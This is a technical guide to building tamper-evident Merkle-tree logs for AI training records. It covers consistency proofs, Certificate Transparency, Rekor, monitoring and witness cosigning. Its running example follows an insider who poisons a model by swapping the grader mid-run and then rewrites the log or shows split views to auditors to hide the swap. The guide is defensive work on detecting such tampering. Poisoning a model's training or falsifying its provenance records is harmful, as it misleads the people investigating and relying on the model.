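An inclusion proof concerns one checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the log has changed since an earlier one. Suppose a colleague kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries. At that point, *i* had no partner on its level, so the old root was H(0x01 ‖ *k* ‖ *i*). The log now has seven entries and a new root.

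To show that the first six entries are the same, the log supplies *i*, *j* and *k*. The colleague makes two calculations from those hashes:

1. Old root: compute H(0x01 ‖ *k* ‖ *i*) and compare it with the root in the saved checkpoint.
2. New root: compute *l* = H(0x01 ‖ *i* ‖ *j*), then H(0x01 ‖ *k* ‖ *l*), and compare the result with the root in the new checkpoint.

Both calculations use the same two hashes, *k* and *i*, which together cover all six original entries. If both results match, the colleague knows, without reading any entries, that the new log contains the old one unchanged, with one entry added at the end.

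When the log had four entries, its root was *k*, so someone who kept that root needs a proof of only one hash, *l*, to compute the new root. A proof starting from three entries takes four hashes, *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The old root was H(0x01 ‖ *g* ‖ *c*), because entry 2 had no partner yet. To get the new root, the verifier combines *c* with *d* to make *h*, then *g* with *h* to make *k*, and then *k* with *l*.

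### Changing one entry

Suppose the insider rewrites entry 3 so that it lists the original grader. If the insider changes only the stored entry, anyone who checks it gets a new leaf hash, *d′*, and a root that doesn't match even the latest checkpoint. The insider therefore has to update the tree as well, which changes four of its 13 hashes (*d*, *h*, *k* and the root).

The insider, with help from the log administrator, signs a new checkpoint for the altered seven-entry log. The colleague still has the six-entry checkpoint from before the edit and asks for a consistency proof. The log has to supply some value for *k*:

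| Value supplied for *k* | Check against the old root | Check against the new root |
|---|---|---|
| The altered hash, *k′* | Fails, because the old root came from *k* | Passes |
| The original hash, *k* | Passes | Fails, because the new root came from *k′* |

No third value would work, because it would have to equal *k* to pass the check against the old root and *k′* to pass the check against the new one. The only way around this would be to find two different inputs with the same hash.

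A colleague who kept a copy of the original entry 3 could also detect the edit with an inclusion proof. The original entry combined with *c*, *g* and *l* gives the original root, which doesn't match the altered checkpoint. The edited entry gives a root that matches the altered checkpoint but not the original one.

The log's signature helps the colleague convince other people that the old root is real, because without it the insider could claim that the colleague had invented it. If the insider also signs a new version of the six-entry checkpoint, there will be two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed with the log's key. Anyone can see that the two checkpoints conflict, but can't tell from them whether the administrator signed both or someone stole the key.

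### One rollout among 82 million

To check one rollout from step 12,000, an investigator uses 12 hashes from that step's own tree to compute the root recorded in entry 12,143. The investigator then hashes that entry and combines the result with 15 more hashes to compute the root of the main log.

That makes 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, to prove that a particular rollout is among 82 million. The investigator also needs the rollout, its salt, and the main log entry, which is about one kilobyte. Proving that an entry is in the main log takes at most 15 hashes, and the last 32 entries take only nine because they are closer to the root. If the run lasted ten times as long, the maximum would rise to 18.

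Consistency proofs are small too. Laurie et al. show that a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes (the brackets mean rounding up). For 20,000 entries, the limit is 16. A colleague who kept the checkpoint at 12,500 entries would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, to check that the finished log still began with those entries.

The proof doesn't cover entries added after the saved checkpoint, so the insider could still rewrite those.

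### What Crosby and Wallach measured

Crosby and Wallach's log uses a history tree, a Merkle tree that can reproduce its earlier roots. To recover an old root, the log treats all later entries as empty and recomputes the hashes above them. The certificate logs use essentially the same design with a different rule for incomplete trees.

The researchers collected four million system messages from 13 servers in their department and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million events. They tested it on one core of a desktop processor:

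| Task | Proof size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Add an event and sign the new root | No proof | 1,750 per second |
| Add an event, with another machine signing | No proof | 10,500 per second |
| Prove that a recent event is in the log | 2,400 bytes on average | 8,600 per second |
| Prove that any random event is in the log | 3,100 bytes on average | 32 per second |
| Prove that two states of the log are consistent | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes | 10,500 to 18,000 per second |

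Signing took 83% of the time needed to add an event. Proofs for random events were slow because the log was several times larger than the machine's memory, so the machine had to find each piece on disk. An investigator checking a few hundred rollouts would barely notice the delay, but a log that served many auditors would need faster storage.

Crosby and Wallach's proofs are larger than the 864 bytes in the example partly because every hash in their tree comes with 20 bytes of searchable labels and each proof also includes a path to the newest event. Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, an older hash function with 20-byte outputs. A new log should not use SHA-1, because researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

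At these speeds, hashing would probably add little processing time to a training run. Even at 1,750 events per second, the prototype could add and sign 82 million rollouts in about 13 hours of processing, spread over the whole run. The example log would need far fewer signatures because it signs a checkpoint only once every 500 steps.

### Somebody has to check

A tamper-evident log reveals tampering only if someone checks it, so Crosby and Wallach built their design around auditing. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can rewrite the entries it covers without being caught. Each root must therefore have some chance of being audited, and the people who receive roots should pass them to auditors immediately. Otherwise, someone who added an entry could later help the operator remove it.

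The auditors can divide the roots among themselves or check some at random, provided that the operator can't predict which ones they will skip. If audits follow a fixed schedule, insiders who know it can make a change and hide it between two audits.

A simpler approach for a developer is to have software check every checkpoint as it arrives. Each check takes less than a kilobyte of hashes, and the software has to store only the last checkpoint that passed. I would still keep the old signed checkpoints, since they take up little space and may be useful as evidence.

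The transparency.dev article *Transparency Logs* lists four checks that people often confuse: that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries themselves are acceptable. Inclusion and consistency proofs cover the first two. A consistent log may still contain an entry for a grader that nobody approved, so someone has to read the entries to catch it.

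Readers also can't rely on an ordinary search of the log. If an investigator searches for every entry in which the grader changed, the results could omit one, and the proofs for the others would still be valid. The article therefore advises anyone checking the entries to download them all, which is easy with 20,000 entries of one kilobyte each.

Crosby and Wallach's method, Merkle aggregation, works better for 82 million rollouts. The log attaches a flag to each event of interest, and a node has the flag if anything below it does. The hashes cover the flags as well as the events. When an investigator asks for all rollouts scored by an unapproved grader, the log can skip any branch without that flag and prove that the branch contains no matches. However, the developer has to choose the flags when setting up the log, and an insider who controls the process that writes them can leave one off.

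### Storing the tree in tiles

Some log servers, such as Trillian, launched in 2016, compute each proof on request. Newer logs often publish the tree as small files called tiles and let readers assemble the proofs themselves. The hashes and proofs are the same in both designs, as transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains. Tiles are cheaper to serve because ordinary web caches can store and distribute them.

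The documentation for *tiles* (2026), a software package that implements this format, describes tiles of up to 256 hashes. A full tile covers eight levels of the tree but stores only the lowest, since a reader can compute the others from it. A full tile takes 8,192 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. One hash in the next layer of tiles summarises the whole tile.

The example log would need 78 full tiles for its leaves, a partial tile for the last 32, and one more tile to summarise the full ones. These 80 tiles would take up about 640 kilobytes. To check entry 12,143, a reader would download the tile that contains its leaf, the partial tile and the summary tile, about 12 kilobytes in total. That is more than the 480 bytes taken up by the 15 hashes of the finished proof, but the log has less work to do.

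Tiles also help an investigator hide which entry is under suspicion. An investigator who requests a proof for entry 12,143 reveals that entry to the log administrator. One who requests a tile reveals only a group of 256 entries, and one who downloads all 80 tiles reveals nothing about which entry matters. The same applies to downloading the entries themselves if the log also publishes them in groups.

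Once a tile is full, its contents never change, so tiles suit write-once storage. Crosby and Wallach noticed the same property in their tree. The package's rules are stricter and allow a hash to be added to a tile only when the hash is permanent. But those rules constrain only the software, so an administrator with sufficient access to the storage can still replace the files. Readers would detect the replacement by comparing the new tree with a root they had kept.

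### What the proofs guarantee

Suppose a verifier holds the root of a log with *m* entries and receives a later root with a valid consistency proof. Then the first *m* entries are the same in both logs, unless someone has found two different inputs with the same hash. Crosby and Wallach call this property historical consistency.

If two trees of the same size have the same top hash, they must also have the same pair of hashes directly below it, unless two different pairs produce the same hash. The same applies at each level down to the entries. So if the trees have the same top hash but differ in any entry, two different inputs at some level must have produced the same hash.

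This argument depends on collision resistance, which means nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. A weaker property would be enough against someone who has to match an existing file, but an insider may be able to choose both files. They could prepare a harmless grader and a malicious one with the same hash before the run, log that hash, and later show investigators whichever version suited them. For SHA-256, the best general method of finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The 2021 specification allows other hash functions, so a new log could use one of those if someone finds a weakness in SHA-256.

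The verifier must also have kept an earlier root. Otherwise, the insider can replace the whole history. In the seven-entry log, the insider could rewrite entry 3, compute *d′*, *h′*, *k′* and a new root, and sign a new checkpoint. They could then create a new six-entry checkpoint from *k′* and *i*. The new checkpoints would be consistent with each other, and every entry, including the false one, would have a valid inclusion proof. A verifier without an earlier root could therefore run every check in this section and find nothing wrong.

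Rewriting the full log takes more work but is no harder in principle. Every entry after the swap lists the new grader, so the insider would have to rewrite about 8,000 entries and re-sign them with the recorder's key. Rebuilding the main tree takes only 39,999 hashes. If the insider also changed the grader listed in each rollout's record, they would have to rehash nearly 33 million rollouts. That would take longer, mostly because they have to be read from storage, but a dishonest developer has the keys and the computers to do it.

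To prevent this, someone else has to keep a checkpoint made after the swap but before the rewrite. That can be a colleague, but if the developer is dishonest, it has to be someone outside the company. The essential parts of the checkpoint are the log's size and a 32-byte root, which together would fit in a text message.

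## Choosing and running a log: Certificate Transparency and Rekor

A developer can use an existing log design for its training records. Public Merkle-tree logs have recorded website certificates since 2013, and Rekor, a similar log for software signatures, has run since 2021. The certificate logs are an especially useful guide because their operators have publicly reported failures for about a decade.

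### The breach that led to Certificate Transparency

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. Browsers accept it if a certificate authority they trust has signed it, and any trusted authority can sign a certificate for any site.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated the breach for the Dutch government and identified 531 rogue certificates in *Black Tulip*, but they knew the list was incomplete. Someone used one of the certificates, for google.com, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar had detected the breach on July 19 and by the end of the month believed it had contained it. The google.com certificate was discovered only on August 28, when its contents appeared online.

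DigiNotar's own logs could not reliably show what the intruder had done, because most of them were on servers the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries were at best a hint, and their absence did not rule out misuse. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's official records. Since nobody could list all the rogue certificates, browsers and other software had to stop trusting DigiNotar's legitimate ones too. A developer that keeps its training records on servers its training engineers administer could be similarly unable to say which of its models are clean.

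### From submission to refusal

Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the owners of websites can find the ones they never asked for. It works in six steps:

1. The certificate authority prepares a precertificate, which contains everything in the final certificate. As agwa.name's *Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* explains, it also contains a marker that stops anyone from using it as a real certificate.
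2. The authority submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate.
5. The browser checks the signatures on the promises and refuses a certificate that doesn't have enough of them.
6. Monitors download the logs, check the trees, and alert website owners to new certificates in their names.

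A careless or compromised authority can still issue a bad certificate, but browsers refuse it unless it is logged, and logging it lets the website's owner see that it was issued.

The promise in step 3 is the weakest part, because the browser accepts it without checking that the entry reached the tree. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the designers allowed the delay so that logging would not slow down certificate authorities. Several important logs have since missed their deadlines. Newer tile-based logs reply only after the submission is in the tree. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the delay for these logs to one minute.

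A 24-hour delay would be far too long for a training log. If each step of the example run took two minutes, an insider would have 720 steps to act before the log had to record an entry it had promised to include. The data loader should therefore wait for an inclusion proof instead of accepting a promise.

Google Chrome's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of web certificate that is itself a proof of inclusion in a public tree, so an authority can't issue one without logging it. Google plans to begin introducing them for public use in early 2027.

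### What a private training log lacks

A developer who copies the certificate logs' software gets the same tree and proofs, but much of Certificate Transparency's protection comes from the organisations around the logs.

The most important difference is that no outside party enforces logging in a training run. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers made by other companies will reject them otherwise. In a training run, the data loader rejects unlogged data, but a dishonest developer controls both the loader and the service that launches it.

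A training log also has no equivalent of the website owner, who knows which certificates are genuine and has a strong interest in finding any that aren't. Only the developer's staff can say whether someone approved a grader. An outsider who reads the log sees a salted commitment, which looks the same whether the grader is honest or malicious.

Google Chrome requires anyone applying to operate a certificate log to be organisationally independent of the existing operators, and it can remove a log at any time and for any reason. Nobody has that power over a log inside an AI company. If an internal log is run in breach of its rules, the company's leadership decides the consequences.

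### How Rekor records a signature

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and Rekor is its log. Ordinary signing keys are a nuisance to protect for years, so Sigstore uses keys that last only minutes. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the process for a signer, who might be a person or an automated job:

1. The signer logs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token that confirms the identity.
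2. The signer's software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, it is valid for ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file with the private key, which it keeps only in memory.
5. It uploads the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor.

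The file itself stays with the signer. Anyone who later verifies the signature has to know that the signer made it during those ten minutes, so the original Rekor, now called v1, returns a signed time along with a promise to include the entry.

For training records, the identity should belong to the recorder, not an engineer. Sigstore allows this because an identity can be an automated workload as well as an email address. But Sigstore doesn't itself protect against stolen accounts, and an insider with permission to run jobs as the recorder could use its identity without stealing an account.

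### Rekor v2 and why v1 is still the default

In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that publishes its tree as tiles. The log accepts two types of entry. A hashedrekord entry holds a file's hash and signature, and a dsse entry is for attestations, which are signed statements about a file, such as how it was built. The log doesn't store the attestations themselves. It also no longer supplies signed timestamps, so signers have to get them from a separate service.

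Rekor v2 waits until an entry is in the tree and then returns the inclusion proof, which takes a few seconds. Sigstore advises users to save the proof with the signed file instead of asking for it again later. At three seconds per entry, waiting for all 20,000 entries in the example run would take almost 17 hours, or about 2.5% of a run with two-minute steps. Most of that wait would disappear if the recorder submitted each entry while the previous step was still running.

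The redesign makes monitoring much easier. NVIDIA wanted to watch the public log for unauthorized signatures under its AICR project's release identity. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that v1 offered no way to search for that identity, and that the log grew about 50 times faster than a monitor could scan it. With v2, a monitor can download 256 entries at a time, which is about a hundred times faster, so a single process can keep up.

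Sigstore intended to make Rekor v2 the default, but it said in a later post that its public service would keep using v1 by default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 changes how signing software has to behave, and the move to post-quantum cryptography will force another such change, so keeping v1 as the default for now may spare users one of the two. Version 2 is running, and anyone can choose to use it. The post also says that signing software now sends v2 a hashedrekord entry for an attestation, so it no longer has to upload the whole attestation to the log.

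A developer that wants v2 has to select it explicitly and check that its signers are using it. NVIDIA found that a signer with an outdated configuration file can fall back to v1 with only a warning. A training record split between the two logs would appear to have a gap.

### Signing the finished model

Sigstore already has a tool for AI models, but it protects model files rather than training records. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the tool in April 2025, developed with NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a shared standard.

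NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue. Customers check the signature with NVIDIA's own certificate. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it.

In the example run, the insider's grader shaped the last 8,000 steps of training. The release system would then hash and sign the poisoned weights, and every customer's check would succeed. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) say in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that signing protects against someone who uploads an altered model or breaks into the site that hosts it. They list interference with training as a separate threat, and their example is an intern whom ByteDance fired for it, according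 to reports in October 2024.

Model signing is still useful at the end of the record. If the log's last entry and the signed manifest contain the same hash of the final weights, investigators know which run produced the released model. Companies often convert or compress weights before release, which changes the hash, so the log also needs an entry for each conversion.

Meiklejohn and colleagues separately propose that developers commit to their training data with a Merkle tree, so they can later prove whether a particular document was in the dataset. That comes closer to a provenance record, though it leaves out the graders and settings. Sigstore describes datasets and training provenance as future work.

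### Where to keep the log

A developer has four main options. The table's capacity figures are for the example run, which has 20,000 entries, 82 million rollouts and 40 checkpoints.

| Option | Who could rewrite it | What it reveals | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Rekor | Sigstore's operators, if no monitor noticed | The identity, hash and approximate time of every entry, to everyone | The checkpoints, and probably the entries |
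| Private Rekor or Tessera log | Whoever holds the log's key and can write to its storage | Nothing, unless the developer shares it | Everything, including a separate entry for each rollout |
| Cloud ledger service | The cloud provider, while the customer's administrators may be able to delete it | The entries, to the provider | The entries, within the provider's limits |
| Public blockchain | Only someone who controls most of the network | The hash and time of every entry, to everyone | The checkpoints |

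With **public Rekor**, nobody at the developer can alter the record. The service is free, and Sigstore's *Rekor* gives an availability target of 99.5%. But 20,000 public entries would show competitors when a run started, crashed and finished, even if salted commitments hid everything else. The service also limits how fast one user can write. Sigsum (2022), which compares Rekor with Sigsum's own log, mentions that Rekor's operators had added limits based on IP addresses. Sigsum's log reveals less because its entries contain little more than hashes and signatures.

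**A private log** can hold all of the developer's records and keep them confidential. Rekor v2 runs on Tessera, a software library that stores tiles in Google's or Amazon's cloud, a MySQL database or a file system. A developer can also build directly on Tessera to avoid Rekor's restrictions on entry types. A log of 82 million rollouts would be well within the range that certificate logs already handle, since *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) discusses a fault near entry 228 million of one such log.

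Running costs should be modest too, because the example log takes up only 20 megabytes. Aas reports that the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt was spending nearly a million dollars a year on cloud services for its older logs, but each section of those logs took up 7 to 10 terabytes. The example log's main weakness is that either the log administrator or the company can rewrite it.

**A cloud ledger** moves that power to a provider. Microsoft designed one such service, Azure Confidential Ledger, to run inside protected hardware so that Microsoft's own administrators couldn't alter the entries. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) kept a hash-chained history that customers could add to but not edit. Amazon ended support for it in July 2025, and customers had to move their records elsewhere. Training records may need to outlast a cloud product, so a developer that chooses one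 should regularly export the entries and checkpoints in a form that other software can verify.

**A public blockchain** is the hardest of the four to rewrite but has the least capacity. Bitcoin handles roughly seven transactions a second, so recording 82 million rollouts one by one would occupy the entire network for more than four months. Posting 40 checkpoints instead is easy. A private blockchain on the developer's own machines adds little protection, because the same company controls every copy.

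For the example run, the best choice is a private tile-based log, with each checkpoint also sent to at least one place the developer can't edit. Public Rekor or a blockchain could serve as that place, but neither checks that each checkpoint is consistent with the last. A dishonest developer could post checkpoints from two different histories under two identities, wait to see what investigators asked for, and show them the more favorable history. Preventing this requires a witness that compares the checkpoints before signing them.

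### Monitoring the log

An untrustworthy entry can still have valid proofs, so a monitor has to read the entries as well as check the tree. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security firm's work on rekor-monitor, a program that checks Rekor for altered entries and alerts people when someone signs with their identity.

A monitor for the example log should do four things every 500 steps, when a checkpoint is due:

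- Raise an alarm if the checkpoint doesn't arrive.
- Verify the signature and the consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saved.
- Download the 500 or so new entries, about half a megabyte, and recompute the root from them.
- Read those entries and look for missing sequence numbers, unexplained restarts, unfamiliar recorders, and graders that nobody approved.

Recomputing the root from the entries can reveal a fault that a consistency proof misses. The proof contains only hashes from the tree, so every consistency proof can succeed even if the log serves an entry that doesn't match its leaf hash.

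The monitor should store its own copy of the entries and keep checking after training ends, because an insider may not alter the record until someone discovers the poisoning. The monitor and the log should also have different administrators. According to Sigstore's threat model, an attacker who controls both Rekor and its monitors could alter old entries without triggering an alert. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* names Purdue University as one outside monitor of the public log. If the developer might be dishonest, its training log needs an outside monitor too.

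Somebody also has to see the alerts. In July 2025, a software bug caused a certificate log run by Cloudflare to lose some of its tiles. Cloudflare acknowledged that its monitor had detected and logged the problem but had not sent an alert (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). Google's monitor has engineers on rotation who aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). A developer can test its own response by adding an unapproved grader to a practice log and timing how long staff take to act.

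### Most failures are accidents

Andrew Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. Only one failure came from a security compromise. The most common causes were accepting entries before adding them to the tree and storing the log in an unsuitable database, with six failures each. Ayer estimates that three changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures: replying only after storing a new signed root, keeping the log's data in tiles, and using software that tolerates configuration mistakes.

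Given these figures, one failed proof is not enough to accuse anyone. But they are a poor estimate of the odds of tampering in a poisoning investigation, because certificate log operators have little to gain from rewriting their logs, while someone who has just poisoned a model has a strong motive to do so.

The best-documented accident involved a log called Yeti 2022. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries on June 30, 2021, and computed a root that didn't match the signed one. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. After the operator said a bit had flipped, Ayer tried flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn. One of these flips produced a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed root. The likely cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

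The operator couldn't repair the log. They had already signed a root that included the damaged hash, and finding data to match that hash is infeasible. The log became read-only. Websites weren't affected, because browsers require each certificate to carry promises from several logs.

An earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018 was repairable. Andrew Ayer explained in his original message about Yeti that the Nimbus tree was sound but the log was returning the wrong entries, so its operator could correct them to match the signed root.

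Other accidents look much more like tampering. *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) reports that after a database migration, a certificate log showed a few entries with timestamps that were days or weeks too late. In a training log, that could look like backdating or an entry inserted later. In 2016, an operator reused a production log's key for a test log, which produced contradictory signed roots, the classic sign of a log that shows different histories to different people.

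### What to do when a proof fails

To preserve the evidence, whoever runs the monitor should first copy the checkpoint, the proof and the entries to storage that the log's administrators can't reach, and stop new writes to the log. Nobody should repair anything yet, because an administrator who rebuilds the tree and signs a new root to fix a fault is doing the same thing an insider would do to hide an edit.

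Next, someone should repeat the check on another machine with different software. A server error is different from a bad proof. A log run by the Chinese certificate authority TrustAsia began producing errors in late 2025. The operator examined the tree, found no damage, and blamed a software library (Yang, 2025, *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate*).

If the proof still fails, investigators can compare the log's tree with the monitor's copy, starting at the root and following the hashes that differ. In a tree of 20,000 entries, this leads to the first changed entry in at most 15 levels. What changed there usually matters more than the failed proof itself:

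- **The hash in the tree is one bit away from the correct hash of the entry.** This is almost certainly a fault. To disguise an edit this way, an insider would need a false entry whose hash differed from the one in the tree by a single bit, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.
- **The entry's text differs by one bit.** This could be either. In standard text encoding, the characters 2 and 3 differ by one bit, so a single flip turns step 12,000 into step 13,000.
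- **The entry is unreadable, or a block of entries is missing.** A storage fault is likely, but investigators should check whether the damage happens to cover the disputed steps. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported entries missing from a certificate log after its database became overloaded.
- **The entry is valid, well formed and tells a different story.** Hardware doesn't produce a new grader hash with a matching signature. Someone has edited the record, or software has mixed up two genuine ones.
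- **Two signed checkpoints give different roots for the same number of entries.** If the entries behind them have nothing in common, the operator may have reused a key. If they match except for the grader, someone has prepared two histories.

An attacker might also have stolen the log's key. In May 2020, DigiCert (2020) shut down a certificate log because attackers might have obtained its key through flaws in server-management software. The company saw no sign of misuse but told certificate authorities to replace any promises they had received from the log after 5 p.m. on May 2. A developer can set a similar cutoff. Checkpoints that outsiders held before the theft are still good evidence, but anything signed after that needs support from another source.

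If a log is damaged but its tree still matches the saved checkpoints, the operator can restore the entries from the monitor's copy. Monitoring should continue after the repair, because Stradling repaired a corrupted index in April 2026 and then saw signs of corruption again. If the tree contains a bad hash, the developer should freeze the log and start a new one. The new log's first entry should record the old log's size and root and describe the fault.

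The frozen log should stay available. A single bad leaf makes one entry unprovable, but the proofs for all the others still work. Discarding the log would also reward an insider who had flipped a bit to get it discarded.

### Following a failed proof to the swapped grader

Suppose that, months after the example run, the insider persuades the log administrator to help restore the original grader's name to the record. They rewrite entry 12,143 and the 7,857 entries after it, rebuild the tree, and sign a new checkpoint for 20,000 entries.

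That night, the security team's monitor downloads the entries again and computes a root that doesn't match the one it saved at the end of training. The team copies everything and repeats the check with other software, which gives the same result. The saved checkpoint for 12,000 entries still matches, but the one for 12,500 doesn't. The team works down the tree and finds the first difference at entry 12,143.

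The monitor's copy shows that all 7,858 entries changed in the same two places, the grader's commitment and the recorder's signature. Every new commitment is the one for the approved grader, and every new signature is valid. A disk fault, which the administrator suggests, would not produce this pattern. Whoever made the changes needed both the recorder's key and the log's, so the team can start with the few people and processes that had access to both, while allowing for stolen credentials.

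The team also has the original entries, which still produce the saved root. The attempt to erase the swap led investigators to these entries, which show when the grader changed and include the commitment to the replacement.

A real disk fault would look different. If a flipped bit had corrupted the leaf for entry 12,143, every later entry in the run would still list the replacement grader, and the company would lose its proof of only one step out of 8,000.

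A dishonest developer might order its security team to report these findings as data corruption. An outside monitor with its own copy of the entries could make the same comparison and reach its own conclusion. A monitor that had kept only the checkpoints could prove that the record had changed, but not what it previously contained.

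## Having outside witnesses hold the log to one history

The security team caught the rewritten log by using checkpoints it had saved before the rewrite. An insider who already holds the log's signing key when the swap happens can avoid getting caught by keeping two logs from then on and always showing each person the same one, so that no one's saved checkpoint later fails.

### Two valid logs of one run

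In the example run, the training code accepts scores only from a grader whose hash is in the log, so the insider has to log the replacement where the training job will find it. At entry 12,143, the insider splits the log into two trees. Colleagues who run the training job get tree A, which lists the replacement grader. Auditors get tree B, which lists the original grader to the end of the run. To fill tree B, the insider also needs the recorder's key or help from someone who has it.

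| Entries in the log | What colleagues receive | What auditors receive |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | The shared root | The shared root |
| 12,500 | Root A | Root B |
| 13,000 | A root that extends A | A root that extends B |
| 20,000 | The final root of tree A | The final root of tree B |

The first 24 of the run's 40 checkpoints are the same for everyone, and the last 16 exist in two versions. An auditor who asks about entry 12,143 gets a valid inclusion proof for the original grader. When the checkpoint for 13,000 entries arrives, a valid consistency proof connects it to the auditor's checkpoint for 12,500. Colleagues get equally valid proofs for tree A. Both groups could repeat their checks for years without one failing.

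This is a split view. The two signed checkpoints for 12,500 entries are enough to prove it, but someone has to compare them.

### Letting readers compare checkpoints

The obvious remedy is for readers to swap checkpoints, which engineers call gossip. The checkpoints don't have to cover the same number of entries. If an auditor holds one for 12,500 entries and a colleague holds one for 13,000, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two. Nobody can produce that proof if the checkpoints come from conflicting histories.

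Certificate Transparency's designers expected browsers and auditors to gossip but left the method for later. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three methods. First, browsers could return the logs' promises to the websites concerned, which would share them with auditors. Second, browsers and auditors could exchange checkpoints through websites. Third, a browser could report directly to a trusted auditor. The proposal has expired, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists it as dead.

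Gossip is easier for a training log because its few readers could compare roots over the phone. It's worth doing, but the comparison comes after people have already relied on the log, and an attacker may be able to prevent it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a malicious software update that disables the check that would have exposed it. A dishonest developer could more simply forbid its staff to send checkpoints outside the company.

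### Collective signing

In CoSi, a protocol by Syta and colleagues, the operator sends each new statement to a group of witnesses, who check and countersign it before it is published. Readers reject any statement with too few countersignatures, which they can check without contacting anyone. A stolen log key is then much less useful, because the thief can't get a false tree accepted without showing it to the witnesses.

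CoSi combines the countersignatures into one short signature. Each witness *i* has a private key *xᵢ* and a public key *Xᵢ* = *G*^*xᵢ*, where *G* is a public value in a group chosen so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from *Xᵢ* to *xᵢ*. To sign a message *M*:

1. Each witness picks a random secret *vᵢ* and sends *Vᵢ* = *G*^*vᵢ*.
2. The operator multiplies these values together to get *V*, then computes *c* = H(*V* ‖ *M*).
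3. Each witness returns *rᵢ* = *vᵢ* − *c* · *xᵢ*.
4. The operator adds the responses to get *r*. The signature is the pair (*c*, *r*).

A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get *X* and computes *G*^*r* · *X*^*c*. The private keys cancel out, leaving *V*. The reader then checks that H(*V* ‖ *M*) equals *c*. This check takes the same amount of computation no matter how many witnesses signed. Each witness must first prove that it knows its own private key, because otherwise a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's.

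The witnesses pass their values along a branching network, so the operator doesn't have to contact each one directly. In tests with simulated network delays of 100 milliseconds, the prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. Collecting them individually became impractical beyond about 512 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a certificate log server required changing 315 lines of code.

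A training log is unlikely to have more than a dozen witnesses, so it can attach their countersignatures to the checkpoint individually instead of aggregating them. Today's public witnesses work this way.

### One exchange with a witness

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* comes from C2SP, a community project that maintains cryptographic specifications. Suppose a witness last countersigned the example log at 12,000 entries, and the log has now reached 12,500. The log server sends one message with three parts: the old size, a consistency proof (10 hashes, or 320 bytes), and the new signed checkpoint. The witness then does the following:

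1. It looks up the log by name and checks the signature against the key it has on file. It refuses unknown logs and bad signatures.
2. It compares the old size in the message with the size it last countersigned. If they differ, it refuses and replies with its own figure.
3. It verifies the consistency proof from its saved root to the new one.
4. It saves the new size and root.
5. It returns a countersignature that includes the time.

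The witness has to check the old size and save the new one in a single operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could leave the smaller size saved after the witness has signed the larger one, and an insider could then get a different continuation of the log signed.

If the witness has countersigned root A at 12,500 entries, the insider has three ways to try to get tree B signed:

- **Submit root B as an update from 12,000 entries.** The witness refuses because its last size is now 12,500.
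- **Submit root B as an update from 12,500 to 12,500.** When the sizes are equal, the roots must be too, so the witness refuses again.
- **Wait, and submit tree B at 13,000 entries.** This needs a consistency proof from root A to a tree that doesn't extend it, and none exists.

Each attempt gives the witness a contradictory checkpoint signed with the log's own key. The protocol lets witnesses keep failed requests as possible evidence of misconduct.

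A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, so the log server could easily contact witnesses at every step instead of every 500. An insider would then be able to rewrite only the last step or two.

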